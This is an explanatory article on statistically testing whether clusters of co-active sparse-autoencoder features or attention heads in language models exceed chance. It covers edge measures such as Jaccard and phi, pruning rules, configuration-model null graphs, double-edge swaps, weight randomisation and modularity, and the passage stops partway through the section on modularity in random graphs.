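# Testing whether clusters of co-active features in a neural network exceed chance

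## Features, heads and the graph of what is active together

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies which parts of a neural network respond to what, and how those parts combine to produce an output. A large language model has far too many parts to study one at a time, so researchers often sort them into groups. They commonly do this by recording which parts are active on the same pieces of text, drawing a graph that links the parts that are often active together, and running an algorithm that searches the graph for clusters. But such algorithms find clusters in almost any graph, including one whose links are random. To tell whether a cluster reflects something about the model, researchers have to compare it with what chance would produce, and chance can be defined in several ways.

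### Activations, features and attention heads

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, the layers share one running list per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output to it.

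Individual activations are hard to interpret, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations in more readable terms. It holds a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and it approximates the activations x at a given token as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, the directions stay the same for all text, and the coefficients f change from token to token. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the coefficients are zero on any one token. Each direction is a feature, and a feature fires on the tokens where its coefficient is large enough. One feature may fire on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another on the phrase "some of". *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025)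 uses an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The SAE has about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 are active on each token.

SAEs differ in how they keep the number of active features low. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe the main designs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of coefficients for every input and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold and lets the number vary. This difference affects the graph, as explained below.

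Researchers also commonly group attention heads, which sit in parallel within each transformer layer and move information between tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Unlike a feature, which can be off, a head adds something to the residual stream at every token, though sometimes very little.

### Why researchers group features

Ideally one feature would stand for one concept, but in practice related ideas are "scattered across many units" (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, 2026). This is partly because some concepts do not lie along a single direction. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom's 2024 post *Compositionality and Ambiguity* gives the example of the days of the week, which earlier work found arranged in a circle inside language models. A circle needs at least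 two dimensions, but each SAE feature has only one direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states formally that if a concept occupies more dimensions than the number of features the SAE may use at once, accurate reconstruction requires splitting the concept over many features.

The splitting can take two forms, which *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) calls shattering and dilution. In shattering, each feature covers one local region of the concept, so Monday and Tuesday might have separate features. In dilution, overlapping and changing subsets of features represent the same thing redundantly. Diluted features fire together on the same token, while shattered features mostly do not. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines split features as nearly disjoint, because heavy overlap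 would activate many features at once and defeat the purpose of sparsity. Recording which features fire together on each token will therefore reveal diluted concepts more easily than shattered ones.

There is evidence that some groups of co-active features matter to a model's output. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, collected features of Gemma 2 2B that were active together on prompts about countries, words and verbs. When they switched off a group of features related to China and amplified a group related to Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja". Their groups captured such concepts more completely than single features did. These results do not establish whether a clustering algorithm run on the whole dictionary would find equally good groups.

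### From text to a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a co-activation graph, the nodes are features or heads, and an edge represents how often or how strongly two of them are active together. An edge may have a number attached, called its weight. A node's degree is the number of its edges, its strength is the sum of their weights, and a hub is a node whose degree is far above average. A community, or cluster, is a set of nodes with more edges among themselves than expected under a stated null model. A null model is a way to generate random data that keeps chosen properties of the real data and scrambles the rest.

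To build the graph, the researcher must decide when a feature counts as active. Any coefficient above zero could count, but most researchers set a higher threshold to reduce noise. Clarke and colleagues required a coefficient above 1.5 in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and Li, Michaud and colleagues required 1. A single threshold for the whole dictionary favours features whose coefficients tend to be large, so Winnicki and colleagues calibrated a separate threshold for each feature on the range of its scores across the corpus.

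Studies also differ in the unit of text they use to decide whether two features are active together. Clarke and colleagues checked whether both fire on the same token. Winnicki and colleagues checked whether both fire in the same sentence, scoring each feature by its strongest activation there, and then derived paragraph, subchapter and chapter graphs from the sentence data. Li, Michaud and colleagues split documents into windows of 256 tokens. Longer units can reconnect the shattered features, since the features for Monday and Tuesday often fire on the same page even though they rarely fire on the same token.

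Longer units also make each feature appear more common. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens, independently of one another, a window of 256 tokens misses it with probability 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so the feature is active in 92% of windows. Real features tend to fire in bursts, which lowers that figure but doesn't reverse the effect. Longer units also leave less data to count, since 10,000 tokens make only 39 windows of this length.

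With both choices made, the researcher fills in the activation table X, which has one row per unit of text and one column per feature. An entry is 1 if the feature is active in that unit and 0 if it is not. The matrix product XᵀX then gives all the co-activation counts. Its entry for features i and j is the sum, over all rows, of the product of the two features' entries. A row adds 1 to that sum only if both features are active in it, so the total nᵢⱼ is the number of rows in which both are active. The diagonal entries nᵢ are the number of rows in which each feature is active.

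These raw counts already define a weighted graph, but a poor one. A feature's strength in it is the sum of its counts with all other features. Suppose that the rows are tokens, that a TopK SAE keeps exactly 41 features per token, and that every non-zero coefficient counts as firing. Each time feature i fires, exactly 40 others fire with it, so its strength is 40 times its firing count nᵢ, regardless of what it means or which features it fires with. This relation is weaker but still present in designs that let the number of active features vary.

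### Jaccard, phi and correlation

Researchers therefore normalise the counts before using them as edge weights. The Jaccard similarity divides the rows that two features share by the rows in which at least one of them is active:

J = nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ − nᵢⱼ)

It runs from 0, when the features are never active together, to 1, when they always are. Clarke and colleagues chose it because a small subset of features in their data was active on very many tokens, and Winnicki and colleagues used it for the same reason.

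The phi coefficient starts from a different question, namely how far the count departs from what two unrelated features would show. If features i and j fire independently of each other, they should share about nᵢnⱼ/N rows out of N. Phi takes the gap between the observed and the expected count and scales it:

φ = (N·nᵢⱼ − nᵢnⱼ) / √( nᵢ(N − nᵢ) · nⱼ(N − nⱼ) )

It is 0 when the number of co-activations equals the number expected under independence, 1 when the two columns are identical, and negative when the features are active together less often than independence predicts. Jaccard has no negative values, so it gives 0 both to a pair of rare features that have not yet coincided and to a pair of common features that are never active together.

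The Pearson correlation applies to graded activity. For two series x and y, measured over the same tokens and with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

and ranges from −1 to 1. Phi is what this formula gives when both series consist of zeros and ones, so the two measures are really one. Correlation suits attention heads, for which no natural firing threshold exists. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, took the length of the vector that each head adds to the residual stream at each token as the head's activity, correlated these series for every pair of heads, and used the positive correlations as edge weights. In their preferred version they first removed the part of each series that follows the overall size of the residual stream, because all heads read from that stream and may rise and fall with it for no other reason.

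Li, Michaud and colleagues compared Jaccard and phi with three other measures. The Dice score, 2nᵢⱼ/(nᵢ + nⱼ), always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared rows by the count of the rarer feature. The simple matching coefficient counts rows where the features agree, including rows where both are inactive, so it is nearly useless for sparse features. Two features that each fire on 1% of tokens and never fire together still agree on 98% of them.

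### A worked example

Suppose the table has 10,000 rows, one for each token in the corpus. Features A and B fire independently, A on 10% of tokens and B on 20%, so they will fire together on about 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 200 tokens. Features C and D each fire on only 1% of tokens. If they were independent, they would fire together on about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 token, but they fire together on 50.

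For A and B, the Jaccard similarity is 200 / (1,000 + 2,000 − 200) = 0.07, and phi is 0. For C and D, the Jaccard similarity is 50 / (100 + 100 − 50) = 0.33, and phi is (500,000 − 10,000) / 990,000 = 0.49. C and D are related and A and B are not, and both measures reflect this. Ranking by raw counts would put A and B first, because they are active together 200 times and C and D only 50.

Two more pairs show where Jaccard and phi differ. Features E and F fire independently, each on half of all tokens. Feature G fires on 1% of tokens, and feature H fires on 20%, including every token where G fires. G might represent a narrow concept and H a broad one that contains it.

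| Pair | How often each fires | Expected together | Observed together | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, F | 50% and 50% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A, B | 10% and 20% | 200 | 200 | 0.07 | 0 |
| G, H | 1% and 20% | 20 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| C, D | 1% and 1% | 1 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Ranking the pairs by raw count almost reverses the order of their real associations. Jaccard similarity corrects some of this, but it gives the unrelated pair E, F the same score as the strongly related pair C, D, and it scores G, H below A, B. Dividing by the union reduces the effect of frequency but does not subtract the co-activation that frequency alone would produce. The 256-token windows worsen the problem, because two independent features that are each active in 92% of windows have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.86.

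Features as common as A, B, E and F exist. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) note that a substantial fraction of SAE features fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. They found that these features track things like a token's position in its sentence, its part of speech or its first letter. When they removed the part of the activations that these features describe and trained a new SAE on what remained, almost no frequent features appeared. This suggests that the frequent features reflect something in the model rather than accidents of training. But a feature that tracks position in the sentence will fire alongside features for every topic.

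Frequent features become hubs when edges are based on raw co-occurrence counts. Suppose a researcher draws an edge between any two features that fire together on at least 10 of the 10,000 tokens. Feature B, which fires on 20% of tokens, is expected to coincide 10 times with any unrelated feature that fires on 0.5% of them, so it will have edges to most features more common than that. Two unrelated features that each fire on 0.5% of tokens are expected to coincide only 0.25 times, and will get no edge. The edges are therefore concentrated on and among the most common features, and a clustering algorithm may well return that dense core as a cluster.

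A statistical test compares the observed data with a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what chance alone would produce. For a single pair, the null hypothesis could be that each feature keeps its own firing count but fires on randomly chosen tokens. A and B would then fire together on an average of 200 tokens, with a standard deviation, or typical scatter, of 12. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the observed value exceeds the average under the null hypothesis. If A and B fired together on 236 tokens, the z-score would be 3. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. For a z-score of 3, it is roughly 0.001, or one in 740.

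A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, so at one in 740, about 180,000 of them would pass by luck alone. A z-score also depends on the size of the corpus. It measures how hard it is to attribute an association to luck, while phi measures how strong the association is. For this null hypothesis, the z-score equals φ × √(N − 1). The pair with 236 coincidences has a phi of just 0.03, and the same weak association measured on a million tokens would have a z-score of 30.

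To test whether features coincide more than chance, the null hypothesis must account for how often each feature is active on its own. Suppose it instead treats all features as alike. With 41 of 16,384 features active per token, an average pair would coincide about 0.06 times in 10,000 tokens. A and B coincide 200 times, more than 3,000 times that number, so the test would rank them among the most closely related pairs in the dictionary, even though they coincide this often only because both are common.

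Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) write in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* that raw co-occurrence is "confounded by neuron popularity". They grouped a model's own neurons, not SAE features, and linked two neurons when both were among the most influential for the same prompts. They weighted each edge by a z-score that accounted for how often each neuron appeared, and kept the edge only if the pair had coincided at least 5 times with a z-score of at least 8. With ten million prompts, a z-score of 8 by the formula above corresponds to a phi of only about 0.0025, so this cut-off is far better at excluding chance co-occurrence than at excluding weak associations. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons after the clustering. Deng and colleagues took a blunter approach and discarded every feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens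 in a large corpus.

### How thresholds and top-k rules set the degrees

After normalisation, nearly every pair of features still has a nonzero weight, but most clustering methods work better on a sparser graph, so researchers prune edges. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reviews pruning methods used in fields from genetics to finance and reports no consensus on how to choose a threshold, even though results are often sensitive to it.

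The simplest rule keeps every edge above a fixed weight. With Jaccard weights, if one feature fires q times as often as another, their similarity cannot exceed 1/q, even when the rarer feature never fires without the more common one. A threshold of 0.2 therefore removes every edge between features whose frequencies differ by more than a factor of five, which would include the edge between G and H. The remaining edges link features of similar frequency, so clusters in the graph may partly reflect how often features fire. Phi has a similar but higher ceiling.

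Clarke and colleagues searched automatically for the threshold at which the largest connected piece of the graph had at most 200 features, and treated the connected pieces at that threshold as the clusters. In Gemma 2 2B, many features fired together on the special token that marks the beginning of a text. The edges between these features were so strong that the search at first produced a very high threshold for the whole graph, and this uninformative token therefore determined which other edges survived. The researchers then excluded special tokens. Because of the cap of 200, the maximum cluster size is an input to the method rather than a result.

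Another rule, which Masuda and colleagues call proportional thresholding, keeps a fixed share of the strongest pairs. With a share of 1% and a dictionary of 16,384 features, the average degree is about 164 regardless of how strongly the features are related. If the features were all unrelated, the rule would still keep the 1% of pairs that looked strongest by chance.

A top-k rule keeps each feature's k strongest neighbours. A feature with no real relations still gets k edges, to whichever features ranked highest by chance. Feature j can be in i's top k without i being in j's, so the researcher must decide how to make the graph symmetric. If an edge requires only one of the two features to be in the other's top k, every feature has at least k edges, and one that is in many others' top k may have thousands. If both must be in each other's top k, no feature has more than k edges and some lose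 all of them. Winnicki and colleagues kept strong neighbours in their co-occurrence graph and symmetrised it. In a separate graph, built from text descriptions of the features, they used the stricter mutual rule because it removes many one-sided links to hubs.

Pruning changes the pattern of edges as well as their number. Correlation is partly transitive. If two features each correlate at 0.9 with a third, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. Thresholded correlation graphs therefore contain many triangles, and Masuda and colleagues report that this happens even when the underlying data are random and independent. In *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019) applied a threshold to correlated, normally distributed data from a simple model. The resulting graphs had many triangles, short paths and heavy-tailed degrees,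 with a few hubs that had very many edges and many nodes that had few, but they had no communities. Hubs and triangles in a pruned co-activation graph are thus weak evidence of organisation in the neural network. Communities need some further explanation, which could lie in the network, the text or another step in building the graph.

In a short text, features can be strongly correlated by chance. Deng and colleagues correlated features in adjacent layers over the tokens of a single prompt and drew an edge where the correlation exceeded 0.9. Their prompts about capital cities are only about thirty tokens long. Two features that each fire only once in a prompt, on the same token, have a correlation of exactly 1. If the positions were random, about one in thirty pairs of features that fire once would pass the threshold. The interventions provide evidence for the resulting groups of features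 that the correlations could not.

The graph is built and pruned before the clusters are tested. The usual null model for a graph, the configuration model, keeps each node's degree from the pruned graph and is otherwise random. Those degrees depend on how often the features fire, but also on the firing threshold, the length of the text unit, the edge measure and the pruning rule.

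## Random graphs that keep every node's degree

The configuration model produces random graphs in which every node keeps its observed degree. Comparing the observed graph with these shows how much of its clustering the degrees alone would produce. A feature that fires on a fifth of all tokens may have edges to thousands of others, and so to several members of almost any group. The random graphs contain an equally large hub, so that feature's many edges alone cannot make a group look like a cluster.

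*Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) describes an early comparison of this kind, a 1938 study in which Moreno and Jennings asked 26 girls at a New York training school to name three preferred dining partners each. Moreno and Jennings compared the answers with seven graphs they had randomised by hand, in which each girl still made three choices.

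### Cutting edges into stubs

To build a configuration model, a researcher cuts every edge of the observed graph in the middle. A node of degree k then has k half-edges, called stubs, and a graph with m edges has 2m stubs. The researcher picks two stubs at random, joins them into an edge, and repeats until no stubs remain (Wilson, Wang and colleagues, 2014, *A Testing Based Extraction Algorithm for Identifying Significant Communities in Networks*). Every node keeps its original degree because all its stubs are used. The mathematician Bollobás called each complete pairing of the stubs a configuration, which gave the model its name.

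The expected number of edges between two nodes i and j follows directly. Any one stub of node i is equally likely to join each of the other 2m − 1 stubs, and kⱼ of those belong to node j. The probability that it joins node j is therefore kⱼ/(2m − 1). Node i has kᵢ stubs, so the expected number of edges between the two nodes is kᵢkⱼ/(2m − 1), which in a graph of any size is very nearly

kᵢkⱼ / 2m

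In random graphs that have 1,000 edges and keep every node's degree, a node of degree 20 and a node of degree 30 share 600/2,000 = 0.3 edges on average, while two nodes of degree 5 share about 0.01. Modularity, the most common score for a clustering, subtracts this expected number from the observed number of edges.

Random pairing can join two stubs of the same node, which makes a self-loop, or join the same two nodes more than once, which makes a multi-edge. A pruned co-activation graph has neither, and graph theorists call such a graph simple. The researcher could discard every pairing that is not simple and start again, but this soon becomes impractical. If every node of a large graph has degree 10, it takes about ten billion attempts to get one simple graph, according to *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset, 2021). *The probability that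 a random multigraph is simple, II* (2013) proves that, as graphs grow, the chance of getting a simple graph stays above zero only if the sum of the squared degrees grows no faster than the sum of the degrees. Graphs with ever larger hubs fail that condition.

A common shortcut is to delete the self-loops and merge the duplicates. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) notes that this keeps the degrees only approximately. The error is also systematic, because hubs take part in most of the self-loops and duplicates, as Dutta and colleagues point out, so hubs lose the most edges. The null model, which is meant to match the observed degrees, then has smaller hubs than the observed graph.

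### Rewiring by double-edge swaps

Researchers who need simple graphs usually start from the observed graph and rewire it in small steps:

1. Pick two edges at random, a–b and c–d.
2. Choose at random between the two ways to re-pair their ends: a–d with c–b, or a–c with b–d.
3. If either new edge would be a self-loop or already exists, leave the graph as it is. Otherwise, replace the old edges with the new ones.
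4. Count the step in either case, and repeat.

Each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains one, so no degree ever changes.

Maslov and Sneppen, in *Specificity and stability in topology of protein networks*, used such swaps to study 4,549 interactions among 3,278 yeast proteins. They found 20 links among 15 hubs. In the rewired networks, the same hubs had 56 links on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5, so the observed number had a z-score of about −4.8. Without this comparison, they could not have told from the count of 20 that the hubs were linked to each other much less often than their degrees would predict.

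Step 4 determines how often the procedure samples each graph. Suppose that graph X allows 200 legal swaps and graph Y allows 100. A program that counts only successful swaps will, in the long run, visit X twice as often as Y. If it also counts each rejected proposal as another visit to the current graph, it stays longer at Y and visits both equally often. Fosdick and colleagues write that incorrect algorithms tend to overlook this step, and *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (2026) counts proposals instead of accepted swaps for the same reason.

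The researcher also has to decide which graphs count as possible. Fosdick and colleagues distinguish eight spaces of graphs, depending on whether self-loops can occur, whether multi-edges can occur, and whether the stubs of one node are interchangeable. The last distinction makes no practical difference for simple graphs, but when two nodes can share several edges, the choice of space can reverse a finding. In one example, they tested whether 17 barn swallows interacted more with birds of similar colour. The p-value was 0.001 when they recorded only whether two birds had ever met, and 0.85 when they treated every encounter as a separate edge. A researcher faces a similar choice with co-activation counts, which can serve as numbers of parallel edges, showing how often two features fire together, or be reduced to a single edge between features that do so often enough to pass a threshold.

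### How many swaps are enough

After a single swap the graph is almost identical to the original, so the program has to make many swaps before it takes a sample. Mathematicians have proved upper limits on the number needed for some kinds of degree sequence, but these are far too large to be practical. Dutta and colleagues therefore measured how many swaps were needed between samples on 509 networks. They tracked the degree assortativity, which is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge, and checked how many swaps had to separate two samples before their values were unrelated. For simple graphs with a density (the share of all possible edges that exist) below 0.134, a gap of two proposed swaps per edge was enough in nearly all cases. Denser graphs could need a much longer gap, and Dutta and colleagues recommend estimating it for each graph separately. The gap applies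 only once the chain no longer depends on its starting graph. They ran 1,000 swaps per edge before measuring the gap, and they supply a statistical test for when a chain has reached this point.

Common practice is less demanding. The software behind *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* attempts 12 swaps per edge by default. *Vertex Ordering for Exact Triangle Listing* (2026) uses ten successful swaps per edge and five randomised graphs, and cautions that the graphs may not be independent samples.

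A simple check on the randomization is to count how many of the original edges remain. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, rewired a fruit fly's connectome, the wiring diagram of its nervous system. After five accepted swaps per edge, about 0.59% of the 25.6 million original edges were present. Almost every edge had moved several times by then, so most of that 0.59% had probably reappeared by chance.

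In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) built a null model by swapping edges in a network based on the fly's visual system, but made only 0.17 swaps per edge. Each swap moves two edges, so about 70% of the edges would never have moved. Dhiman reports that the fly's wiring produced lower activity than a fully random graph, but not lower than this null model. But two graphs that share most of their edges should behave alike whether or not the wiring matters.

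Too few swaps can bias a test for clusters in either direction. If the rewired graphs still contain parts of the observed clusters, a real cluster will look ordinary. If the graphs come from nearby points in one long chain of swaps, they will resemble each other, so their standard deviation will be too small and the z-score will be too large.

### What the swaps keep and what they destroy

Swaps keep the number of nodes, the number of edges and every node's degree. Other properties drift towards values typical of graphs with those degrees, and these values need not be zero. A graph of 133 nodes and 717 edges would contain about 210 triangles even if its edges were placed uniformly at random. Wang (2026) built a graph of this size from GPT-2's attention heads in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. Rewired graphs also divide into apparent clusters. *Simulated evolution of protein-protein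 interaction networks with realistic topology* (2015) reports that rewiring lowered the modularity of human, yeast and fly protein networks, but only to between 0.59 and 0.72.

An observed graph that differs from its rewired versions therefore has structure that its degrees do not explain, but that structure may not be communities. Thresholded correlation graphs have many triangles even when the data contain no communities (see the previous section), and swaps remove those triangles. A co-activation graph could differ from the null model for that reason alone.

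Swaps also destroy the graph's layer order. If attention heads in neighbouring layers tend to be active together because they receive similar input, the observed graph will have far more edges between neighbouring layers than the rewired graphs. The heads in a block of adjacent layers could then pass as a significant cluster even though they share only their position.

One remedy is to accept a swap only if it leaves the number of edges between each pair of layers unchanged. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) applies a similar restriction to the brain of a fruit fly larva, with 18 classes of cells in place of layers. Ordinary swaps had destroyed the connectome's community structure. The restricted swaps kept the arrangement of the cell classes fixed and still displaced about 84% of the edges, with fewer than one in 10,000 stuck in place. It is important to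 check how many edges move because extra restrictions can prevent swaps from reaching some of the allowed graphs. Fosdick and colleagues note that swaps cannot reach all the graphs with a given number of triangles, even when each step exchanges three or four edges at once.

### Exact degrees and average degrees

Some null models keep the degrees only on average. In the Chung-Lu model, each pair of nodes receives an edge independently, with probability kᵢkⱼ/2m. *Scaling laws in empirical networks* (2026) uses it alongside the configuration model, sampling the latter by swaps. A Chung-Lu graph needs no long chain of swaps, but the degrees vary from one graph to the next. A node with an expected degree of 4 will have no edges in about 2% of the graphs, and the degree of a hub expected to have 100 edges will typically vary by about 10. This variation affects a test of one small cluster, because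 the total number of edges its members have is no longer fixed.

Chodrow (2019) points out in *Moments of Uniform Random Multigraphs with Fixed Degree Sequences* that Chung-Lu is the only common model for which kᵢkⱼ/2m is exact, although researchers often describe the expression as the expectation for a random graph with fixed degrees. The error is negligible for random pairing, as the derivation above shows, but it can be large for simple graphs.

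### Where the formula assumes a sparse graph

Wang's graph of 133 heads has 717 of 8,778 possible edges, a density of 8%. Ignoring edge weights, 2m is 1,434, and its square root is about 38. If two heads both have degrees above that, the formula gives an expected number of edges greater than one. For two heads of degree 60, it gives 2.5 edges, but a simple graph allows at most one edge between them.

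This problem can occur even at low density. In a graph of 16,384 features that keeps the strongest 1% of pairs, the formula exceeds one for any two features that each have more than about 1,640 neighbours. One-sided top-k pruning can produce hubs of that size. Fosdick and colleagues state that the formula is accurate for simple graphs that are large and sparse enough and whose largest degrees are limited enough, but that nothing guarantees its accuracy in a finite graph.

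A small example shows where the errors fall. A graph has ten nodes, two of them hubs with degree 9 and the other eight with degree 2. Each hub must link to all nine other nodes, which gives the eight non-hubs their two edges each, so only one simple graph has these degrees. It has 17 edges, so 2m = 34.

| Pair | Expected edges by the formula | Actual edges |
|---|---|---|
| The two hubs | 2.38 | 1 |
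| A hub and another node | 0.53 | 1 |
| Two of the other nodes | 0.12 | 0 |

The formula assigns more edges between hubs than they can have, so the excess edges go from the hubs to other nodes. A clustering score that relies on the formula will therefore be too low for a real cluster of hubs and too high for a hub grouped with its low-degree neighbours.

The remedy is to replace the formula with an average over many correctly sampled graphs. Fosdick and colleagues tested this on a network of social support in two South Indian villages, in which a pair of people can share several edges (multi-edges). They ran one clustering algorithm from the same 100 starting points, using first the formula and then the average. With more than two clusters, the results differed in the vast majority of cases. For graphs with multi-edges, Chodrow derived a corrected formula that needs no sampling. On a high-school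 contact network, its average relative error was about a tenth of the standard formula's.

The procedure also rejects more swaps when the graph is dense. In a graph with density ρ, each of the two edges that a swap would add already exists with probability of about ρ, so the chance that at least one of them exists is about 1 − (1 − ρ)² = 2ρ − ρ². Dutta and colleagues use this formula to estimate how often the procedure rejects a swap. The estimate is 16% at the density of Wang's graph, 75% at a density of 0.5 and 99% at 0.9.

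Hubs can block more swaps than this estimate implies. The ten-node graph has a density of 38%, for which the estimate is 61%, yet no swap is possible. The null model then contains only the observed graph, so the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. Less extreme graphs may allow some swaps but still permit little change in the wiring. In such cases, failing to exceed the null model is weak evidence against clusters, because the degrees already fix most of the graph.

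### What to do with the weights

The limiting case is an unpruned co-activation graph in which every pair of features has a positive weight. Only one wiring is then possible, so all the information is in the weights. Pruned graphs usually have weights too, so a swap must also assign weights to the new edges.

Suppose that edge a–b has weight 0.9 and edge c–d has weight 0.1, and that a swap replaces them with a–d and c–b. If a–d takes the weight 0.9, nodes a and c keep their strengths (the total weight of their edges), but node b loses 0.8 and node d gains 0.8. If c–b takes it instead, b and d keep their strengths while a and c do not. Preserving strength at only one end of each edge can be useful in a directed graph. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* keeps each weight with the neuron that sends the signal, so every neuron's total outgoing weight stays exactly the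 same. Co-activation has no direction, so half the nodes in each swap change strength unless the two weights are equal. Fosdick and colleagues wrote in 2016 that randomising edges and their weights while keeping both degrees and strengths was, in general, an open problem.

Researchers therefore use several approximate procedures, which test different hypotheses:

| Procedure | What it keeps | What a significant difference indicates |
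|---|---|---|
| Rewire, then shuffle the weights over the new edges | Degrees and the set of weights | Structure beyond these, though unequal strengths could be enough |
| Rewire, then fit the weights to the old strengths | Degrees, the set of weights and, approximately, strengths | Structure that degrees and strengths do not explain |
| Keep the wiring and shuffle the weights | Every edge and the set of weights | The heavy edges are not in random places |

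The difference between the first two rows matters for features whose edges are all unusually heavy. Shuffling gives such a feature ordinary weights, so a group of these features may stand out from the null model only because its members all have heavy edges.

Fitting the weights to the strengths can itself go wrong. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on human connectomes. Simulated annealing, which searches for an arrangement of the weights that brings every node's strength close to its original value, produced strengths that correlated with the originals at 0.996 or more. A shortcut that sorts the weights and gives the heaviest to the edges between the strongest nodes reached only 0.88. It also concentrated the heavy weights on the hubs, so that an edge's weight correlated with the strengths of the nodes it joins at 0.99, compared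 with 0.44 in the real connectomes. Researchers who use this kind of null model should therefore measure the strengths afterwards.

### Separating wiring from weight placement

Rewiring a weighted graph changes two things at once: which nodes share an edge, and which edges carry the heavy weights. A single z-score mixes the two effects. Bertamini and colleagues separate them with an intermediate graph, which keeps the observed wiring but receives its weights by the same rule as the null model. Let s be the score of the observed graph, s̄ the average score of the intermediate graphs, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation for the rewired graphs. Adding and subtracting s̄ gives

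(s − μ)/σ = (s̄ − μ)/σ + (s − s̄)/σ

The left side is the usual z-score. On the right, the first term is the effect of the wiring and the second is the effect of weight placement.

Suppose a clustering score is 0.40 for the observed graph, 0.36 on average when only the weights are shuffled, and 0.30 on average when the graph is rewired as well. The scores of the rewired graphs have a standard deviation of 0.02. The usual z-score is then 5, of which 3 comes from the wiring and 2 from the placement of the weights. The 0.36 has to be an average over many shuffles. In the connectome data, Bertamini and colleagues found that a single shuffle added noise of about one z-score unit, enough to change the sign of the wiring term for some people.

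They applied the method to a claim that human brain wiring is especially good for computation. Earlier studies had used connectomes as fixed artificial networks, training only a simple output stage, and found that real connectomes outperformed rewired ones. Across 200 adults, weight placement accounted for 28% of that advantage when the null model shuffled the weights, 56% when it used annealing and 75% when it used the sorting shortcut. With shuffled weights, the average z-score fell from 0.98 to 0.70, so a small effect of wiring remained. On a separate memory test, separating the effect of weight placement from that of wiring changed an apparent deficit of −2.76 to a slight advantage of 0.30.

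The identity holds for any score computed on a weighted graph. In a co-activation graph, the wiring term reflects which pairs of features keep an edge after pruning, and the placement term reflects which of those pairs have the largest weights. Their relative sizes depend on the pruning threshold. If the threshold is so low that every pair keeps its edge, rewiring changes nothing, so the wiring term is zero however strongly the features cluster.

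## Scoring a whole partition against random graphs

Researchers use the configuration model's expected number of edges to score a partition, which is a division of the graph in which every node belongs to exactly one group. Modularity, written Q, is the share of edges that fall inside the groups minus the share expected from the degrees alone:

Q = Σ [ l/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups, where m is the number of edges in the graph, l is the number inside the group, and d is the total degree of the group's nodes. The second term comes from pairing stubs at random. A random stub belongs to the group with probability d/2m, so both ends of a random edge belong to it with probability about (d/2m)². In a weighted graph, m and l become total weights and d becomes the group's total strength.

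Take two groups of four nodes, each fully linked, with one edge joining them. Each group has 6 internal edges, so m = 13, and 12 of the 13 edges fall inside the groups. In each group, three nodes have degree 3 and the node with the joining edge has degree 4, so d = 13. The score is

Q = 12/13 − (13/26)² − (13/26)² = 12/13 − 1/2 ≈ 0.42

Other partitions of the same graph score lower:

| Partition | Share of edges inside | Share expected | Q |
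|---|---|---|---|
| The two groups of four | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| One joining node moved to the other group | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| All eight nodes in one group | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every node on its own | 0 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

An algorithm that searches for the partition with the highest Q would therefore find the two groups.

### High modularity in random graphs

Random graphs can score above 0.42, so that score alone is not evidence of communities. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) considers a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair has an edge with probability 0.02, giving about 400 edges. If the nodes are divided at random into seven equal groups, each group contains about 8 edges and Q is close to 0. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that at least one of them typically has about 36 edges in each group.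 Its modularity is about 7 × 36/400 − 1/7 = 0.49, higher than the 0.42 of the two fully linked groups.

For graphs of this kind, Guimerà and colleagues give an approximate formula for the highest Q, where n is the number of nodes and k the average degree:

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√n) × (2/k)^(2/3)

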